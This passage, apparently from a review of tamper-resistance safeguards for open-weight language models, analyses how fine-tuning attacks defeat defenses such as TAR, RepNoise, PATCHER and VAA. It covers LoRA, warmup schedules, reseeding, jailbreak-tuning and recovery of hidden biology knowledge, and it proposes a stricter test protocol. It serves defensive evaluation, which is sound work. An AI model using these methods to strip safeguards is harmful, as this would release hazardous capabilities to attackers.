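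Retain accuracy fell by similar amounts in the chemistry version (11.7 points) and the cybersecurity version (7.5 points). The refusal version's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3, even after 100 further steps of ordinary instruction training meant to restore its abilities. Qi and colleagues warn that evaluations can easily miss a safeguard's side effects, so these scores may not reflect all the damage.

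PATCHER's effect on general ability is harder to determine because the PATCHER paper measures usefulness only after further fine-tuning. After attacks that mixed harmful examples with general instructions, PATCHER scored 41.9% on MMLU, compared with 35.7% for plain safety training.

Neither project reports general ability for different attack lengths or numbers of attackers, so how stronger attackers affect the model for honest users is unknown. A defender who changes the attackers should measure retain accuracy again and readjust the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, since the old weight may no longer give the same balance between tamper resistance and general ability.

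## Average or worst attacker, and how to find the ones left out

A defender who trains against several attackers has to combine their results into one loss, and the method of combining them determines which attackers the training focuses on. TAR averages the results. But a real attacker can try several attacks and keep only the most successful model, so their success depends on the best attack rather than the average.

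### Mean, maximum and reweighted losses

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the tamper-resistance loss after attacker $i$, and let $p_i$ be the probability of drawing that attacker. The defender could minimize any of these:

$$J_{\mathrm{mean}}=\sum_i p_iL_i,\qquad J_{\max}=\max_i L_i,\qquad J_{\mathrm{rew}}=\tau\log\sum_i p_i\,e^{L_i/\tau}.$$

The reweighted objective, $J_{\mathrm{rew}}$, lies between the other two. Its gradient is a weighted average of the attackers' gradients, with weights

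$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{L_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favor attackers that currently succeed. A very high temperature gives the mean, and a temperature near zero gives the maximum.

Suppose three equally likely attackers leave losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, so the safeguard holds against the first two and fails against the third.

| Objective | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 0.3 | Weight on 2.0 | Value |
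|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.83 |
| Reweighted, τ = 1 | 12% | 14% | 74% | 1.20 |
| Reweighted, τ = 0.5 | 3% | 3% | 94% | 1.48 |
| Maximum | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

The choice of objective can change which update looks better. One update might lower the two small losses to 0.05 and 0.10 and leave the third at 2.0, while another lowers the third to 1.7 but raises each of the others by 0.1. The first update is better under the mean (0.72 against 0.80), although an attacker who can use all three attacks would gain just as much as before. The second is better under the maximum and both reweighted versions.

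Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users removing a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns someone trying to remove it. The mean over simulated attackers suits average-case safety fairly well if those attackers behave like ordinary users. Researchers mostly present open-weight defenses as addressing worst-case security.

Group-robust training reaches similar weights gradually. After each round, the defender multiplies every attacker's weight by $e^{\gamma L_i}$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed step size, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If $\gamma=1$ and the losses stayed the same, the third attacker's weight would rise from 33% to 74% after one round and 94% after two. It would keep rising until training brought that attacker's loss down.

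VAA, the defense that held on Zephyr-7B, applies this idea to groups of training examples. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it first fine-tunes the model on harmful data as a trial and splits the safety examples into those the model forgets and those it remembers. Training then gives more weight to whichever group the model currently handles worse. A defender could use groups of attackers instead of groups of examples, but VAA's results don't show whether that would work.

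### What an average hides

Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method to be robust under the tests they considered. That reasonably describes its average score, but not its score against LoRA.

Qi and colleagues criticize averaging over attackers because it counts similar attacks repeatedly. The first version of the TAR paper used 28 test attackers for biosecurity. Twenty fine-tuned on the same biology text with different settings. Only two used LoRA, the most effective attack, so it had little influence on the average.

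The updated list of 26 has the same problem. Its attackers fall into seven kinds, according to whether they change the data, optimizer, schedule, batch size, learning rate, trainable weights or nothing but the length. (The attacker that changes both the learning rate and the schedule counts under learning rate here.) These are four ways to summarize the same results, calculated from the rounded scores for each attacker except for the published average in the first row:

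| Summary of TAR's biosecurity tests | Post-attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average over all 26 attackers | 35% |
| Average over the seven kinds | 39% |
| Average of the best attack of each kind | 44% |
| Best attack | 68% |

Grouping the attackers makes the average less dependent on how many near-duplicates the list contains, but it still hides the best attack.

### Why the maximum is hard to train on

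The defender has to run every attacker before each update to find the worst one. With TAR's six biosecurity attackers, 750 updates would take 288,000 attack steps instead of 48,000, and the defender would discard five of every six runs.

The choice would also be noisy. Suppose the six attackers are equally effective, with a true average loss of 1.0, and individual runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the six measured losses will then average about 1.38. The defender would seem to have found a weak spot each time, but would have found only the run with the most favorable random seed. The next update would probably respond to a different attacker, purely by chance.

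Sometimes the attacker with the highest loss is the wrong one to train against. An attack with an excessive learning rate can leave a refusal model producing nonsense, so its loss on safe answers is very high even though the attacker has gained nothing. An attacker with enormous data and computing power might beat any defense. If either has the highest loss, training against the maximum would focus entirely on that attacker, perhaps neglecting others that the model could learn to resist.

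Reweighting avoids some of this. The defender keeps a record of each attacker's recent losses and draws one attacker per update with probabilities $q_i$, so each update still needs only one attack. Setting a minimum probability for every attacker keeps the record reasonably current. With a minimum of 5%, each of TAR's attackers would run about 38 times or more over 750 updates. The defender should first exclude attacks that ruin the model, and could cap the weights so that no single attacker dominates training.

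Reweighting is less useful for PATCHER, which has only 15 attacks in which to learn which attacker is worst. In the previous section's comparison, choosing attacks by their recent results worked well for image classifiers, but that experiment could run a new attack at every training step. No one seems to have directly compared the mean with a reweighted objective for language models yet.

### Adding an attacker after it succeeds

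A simpler approach is to train on the average, search for an attack that breaks the model, add it to the training list and continue. Tamirisa and colleagues added the harmless-first attacker to TAR in roughly this way. The method approximates training on the maximum, but the defender searches for the worst attacker only occasionally instead of at every update. The search can also cover settings missing from the original list, which reweighting that list cannot do.

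As with TAR's own test list, the defender may gradually fit the model to the tests. The finished model may then be no better against attacks that the search missed.

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. They searched for the most effective version of a deliberately weak LoRA attack, limited to 64 steps and to data with 2% harmful examples. They tuned the settings of two defenses against that one attack, then searched for the most effective weak and full-strength attacks on each tuned model.

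Tuning helped against weak attacks. The StrongREJECT score started at 0.56 on two of the models, and Booster lowered it to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B but only to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Against full-strength attacks, every version of both defenses ended at 0.82 or higher. Resistance to the weak attack was a poor predictor of resistance to the strong one, even though both attacks used LoRA on similar data.

Defenders can keep the benefits of this approach by splitting the attackers they discover into two lists. They can use the first freely during development, but should run the second only on the finished model. If an attacker on the second list succeeds and they train against it, they need to replace it with a new one.

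### Repeating the same attack

In tests by Qi and colleagues, changing only the random seed overturned results for two published defenses, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise, a refusal safeguard by Rosati and colleagues, trains the model so that its internal signals on harmful requests resemble random noise, without simulating attacks. Rosati and colleagues had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

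Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise with the original code, model and settings, but shuffled the training data. The original tests had used a fixed order, so repeating them always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran the attack five times at each of three learning rates, and the published results fell within the range of outcomes. But at the two higher rates, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as the same attack on a model without RepNoise.

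For TAR, they repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks, again five times each. In the original tests, two of these attacks failed completely and one partly succeeded, reaching about 45% accuracy on the biosecurity questions. For each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of about 70%. The published figures were again within the range of the new runs, so the original tests had happened to use runs that favored the defense.

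TAR's developers responded by asking Qi and colleagues to test the second released version of the model, and these results are for that version. The developers also shortened their test attacks to 500 steps after finding the shuffling fault, so the new seeds don't directly contradict TAR's updated results.

Someone who attacks a downloaded model can rerun a failed attack as often as they can afford. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability

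$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that works one time in five will succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time.

The same formula shows how much a defender can conclude from failures. An attack that works 63% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. After five failures, a 45% success rate is about as hard to rule out, and after 20 failures, so is a 14% rate. TAR's updated tests used three seeds per attack, which is enough to notice large variation but not to show that an attack rarely works.

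### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues also changed the learning-rate schedule of one of TAR's original attacks. The original schedule raised the rate over 30 steps and then kept it constant. Theirs raised it over 100 steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve, with the same data, optimizer and peak rate. The original attack sometimes failed, but the new one recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time.

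They found a likely reason in the first few steps. TAR makes the attacker's gradients extremely large at the start, which sharply raises the loss and may damage the model. A longer warmup keeps the early steps small, so the loss falls smoothly. At a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the first nonzero rate is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ with a 30-step linear warmup and 2 × 10⁻⁷ with a 100-step one.

This is awkward for TAR, because its developers chose the entropy loss to avoid a similar early explosion. It is also consistent with TAR's weakness at low learning rates, since the learning rate stays at or below 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the first ten steps of a 100-step warmup. All of TAR's simulated attackers started at the full learning rate, so the model was never trained against warmup. Adding warmup to some of them would take no extra attack steps.

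Even the choice of fine-tuning software affected how well the attacks worked. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's widely used trainer in place of each project's own code. The nominal settings were the same, but details such as which parts of the text counted toward the loss differed slightly. Attacks on both defenses became more reliable, and RepNoise became about as vulnerable as the undefended model.

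Changing the fine-tuning data showed that the safeguards hid abilities rather than removing them. With the long warmup and cosine schedule, fine-tuning the TAR model only on text from its retain set recovered much of its score on hazardous biology. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated material couldn't bring the information back if the model had lost it.

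The first version of TAR could show some of this ability without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on the standard test, which gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or people find the answer in the model's full reply. This result is ambiguous by itself, because always choosing the longest answer scores about as well. Together with the recovery on harmless data, though, it suggests that much of the knowledge had survived.

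The second version of TAR no longer had this weakness, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. This hurts honest users, and a hazardous-knowledge score doesn't measure it.

### Tuning the attack to each model

These failures came from a few hand-picked changes. Hossain and colleagues search more systematically in TamperBench, their collection of attacks and tests. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they run 40 trials:

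1. Choose a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, a length between 16 and 1,024 steps, a constant or cosine schedule, and one of three prompt formats. For LoRA attacks, also choose the rank.
2. Run the attack and measure both harmfulness and general ability.
3. Use the results so far to choose more promising settings for the next trial.
4. After all the trials, discard every model that lost more than 10% of its general-ability score, and keep the most harmful of the rest.

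They then report each model's highest score across all the attacks and its average over the malicious ones. A form of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains on harmful examples whose prompts present the request as educational, had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. But its average score was 0.84, against 0.82 for full-parameter fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so after tuning, the kind of attack made little difference on most models.

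TAR appears in these tests in several forms, with different results:

| Version of TAR | Test | Score without TAR | Score with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by its developers | Best attack of any kind | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Rebuilt from the original code, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average over malicious attacks | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rebuilt from the original code, two other models | Average over malicious attacks | — | No effect |

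The released version looks better when measured by refusal rate. After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A second judge also gave it an average score of 0.41 under malicious attacks, well below the undefended model's 0.76. The size of TAR's benefit therefore depends a good deal on the judge.

Hossain and colleagues compare the released model's loss of ability with the published figures for TAR's biosecurity version. If that is the version they tested, they were measuring refusal in a model whose safeguard was meant to remove knowledge. Their results would be weak evidence of how well TAR blocks the attacks it trained against.

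Their search also leaves out some important settings. It always uses AdamW and a batch size of 16, and its list of settings doesn't include warmup, which made a large difference against TAR. Forty trials are far better than one, but they can only find weaknesses within the range the tester chose.

### Continuing the attack

Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of training. Their 72 runs, described earlier, covered six defenses, four models and three peak learning rates. In every run, harmfulness was higher at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372.

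"Higher than at release" is a low bar for calling a defense eroded. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and an attacker would hardly benefit from the smallest. The table shows some contrasting cases, all at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness during the attack | Ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
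| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine's failure on Llama-2 is the clearest, because the attacker ended up with a more harmful and more capable model. CTRAP was meant to make the model collapse, but the model lost only about an eighth of its ability. On Qwen3, VAA left the attacker with a model that did little better than guessing.

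VAA withstood attacks on Zephyr at all three learning rates, but it had already lowered the model's ability score by over a third before any attack. The undefended model scored 0.664. Zloczower and colleagues caution that a longer attack might still break the defense.

Each run used a single seed. Seeds mattered so much for TAR and RepNoise that the numbers for any one run could easily change, but chance is very unlikely to explain 72 increases out of 72. The experiment is strong evidence that short tests overstate resistance. It doesn't show how much a longer simulation would have helped, because TAR was not among the six defenses and none of the six simulates more than one attack step.

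### Resistance or damage

A low harmfulness score after an attack can mean that the model is protected or that it no longer works. Damage to the model seems to explain a good part of TAR's result. Hossain and colleagues found that the released TAR model scored 18% on a hard general-knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from formatting, because 22% of its replies had no answer letter. When another model graded the replies by their content, the score rose only to 24%.

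This also affects how to read the limit on lost ability. The limit is relative to the defended model, so an attack on a TAR model could count as a success even if the model then scored about 16%, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. An attacker would probably prefer a weaker, undefended model.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) combines safety and ability in a single score. Every 100 steps of a 500-step attack, it multiplies the model's error rate on hazardous biology by its accuracy on general tests, then averages the products. A model that resists the attack for 400 steps therefore scores better than one that fails after 50, even if both end in the same state.

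TAR came last of the eleven models they tested. Its score is 0.145 in their paper's table and 0.161 in the text, but it is last either way. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.316. TAR's average error rate on hazardous biology was 91.7%, higher than the 75% expected from guessing among four options. Its average general accuracy was 14.4%, also worse than guessing. The model was probably failing to give a valid answer to many questions of both kinds, which would make the high error rate on hazardous biology poor evidence of protection.

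These attacks used four datasets adapted from TAR's own tests, so they are fairly close to the conditions that TAR trained for. The results suggest that training against simulated attackers did keep useful answers from an attacker, but largely by making the model break. A defender could accept that if it happened only under attack, but TAR's ability is low even before any attack, so honest users are affected too.

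### When someone else reruns the defense

Independent tests help because developers tend to find attacks that their own method can handle. But a defense can also do badly in these tests because another team trained it badly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* reports TAR's worst published result, a 91.2% attack success rate on AdvBench with a standard deviation of 4.2 points over five seeds. The attack success rates with the two other attack datasets were 92.1% and 97.0%.

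The seeds make it very unlikely that this was an unlucky run of the attack, but they don't show that the defense was properly trained. The developers of PATCHER, a competing method, trained this version of TAR themselves, on a different model and with the smaller batches and much heavier tamper-resistance weight described earlier.

Their TAR model seems to have been poor at refusing harmful requests even before any fine-tuning attack. They tested it with prompt attacks, which leave the weights unchanged. One method, which searches for text to add to a harmful request, succeeded 67.5% of the time against TAR and 53.5% against plain safety training. Another, which shows the model examples of harmful answers, succeeded 40.5% of the time against TAR and 12.0% against plain training. The TAR model's failure after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about the choice of simulated attackers.

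The refusal results from Hossain and colleagues are probably more representative. They copied the original code and checked their version against the five test attackers in the TAR paper. It averaged 0.717 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.760 without the defense, a small improvement similar to the one the TAR paper reported.

Hossain and colleagues also examined a version of TAR that came with the code for another defense, T-Vaccine. Its simulated attacker takes one step of SGD, whereas the original's takes 64 steps of AdamW. This version was one of the two defenses they tuned against the weak attack. It lowered that attack's score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22, but it failed against the strong attack. A reader who knew only that "TAR" had failed might conclude that simulating 64 steps doesn't work, when this version had simulated only one. Anyone who reruns a defense should therefore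 publish the settings of its simulated attackers and first try to reproduce one of the original results.

### A test for the finished model

A defender can combine these lessons in a test that comes closer to what a real attacker would do.

1. **Hold out whole kinds of attacker.** Before training, set aside at least one data source, one loss, one optimizer and one way of changing the weights. A new learning rate within the training range is not a new kind. TAR and PATCHER each ran such a test, perhaps unintentionally, when they trained only against full-parameter attackers and then faced LoRA.
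2. **Tune every attack on the defended model.** Search over learning rate, schedule, warmup and length for each kind separately, and discard models that are no longer useful. Run the same search on an undefended model to make sure that the attack works at all.
3. **Lengthen the attack until doubling it stops helping.** Zloczower and colleagues take this check from research on image classifiers. Separate runs are best for comparing lengths, because early checkpoints from a long run can mislead. In their 3,375-step attacks, for example, the learning rate was still warming up at step 300.
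4. **Repeat the best attack of each kind with new seeds.** The seeds should change the order of the data, and the defender should report every result, including the highest.
5. **Report the worst case for each kind and overall.** An average can accompany these figures but shouldn't replace them.

The fourth step also corrects the bias that comes from picking the best result of a search. Suppose 40 attacked models all guess independently on a test of 100 questions, the number that Dahlgren and Muhamed use for each benchmark. The average score would be about 25%, but the best model would score about 34% by luck. With the 868 filtered biology questions described earlier, the best would score about 28%. Repeating the chosen attack with fresh seeds, and preferably fresh questions, gives a fairer estimate of what it achieves.

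This kind of testing takes a lot of compute. Six kinds of attack with 40 settings each, at 500 steps per run, come to 120,000 attack steps. Ten repeats of the best setting for each kind add 30,000. The total is about three times the number of attack steps in TAR's biosecurity training. A defender with less compute could run fewer trials per kind, which is probably better than dropping whole kinds, since the most damaging unexpected attacks on TAR and PATCHER used settings that training had left out.

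If a held-out attacker succeeds, it makes sense for the defender to add it to training before release. But the test result then applies only to the earlier model, and the retrained model needs to be tested against a different kind of held-out attacker.

Some attacks don't involve fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that tests of harmful fine-tuning give an incomplete picture of tamper resistance, because someone who runs a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with much fewer resources than fine-tuning takes. Training against simulated fine-tuning attackers can't be expected to cover all of these other attacks, so the defender should test them separately and say which ones the safeguard is meant to resist.

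Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes as a model for claims about tamper resistance. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. To make a comparable claim about a language model, testers would state the kinds of attacker, the number of steps, the amount of data and the number of settings they tried.
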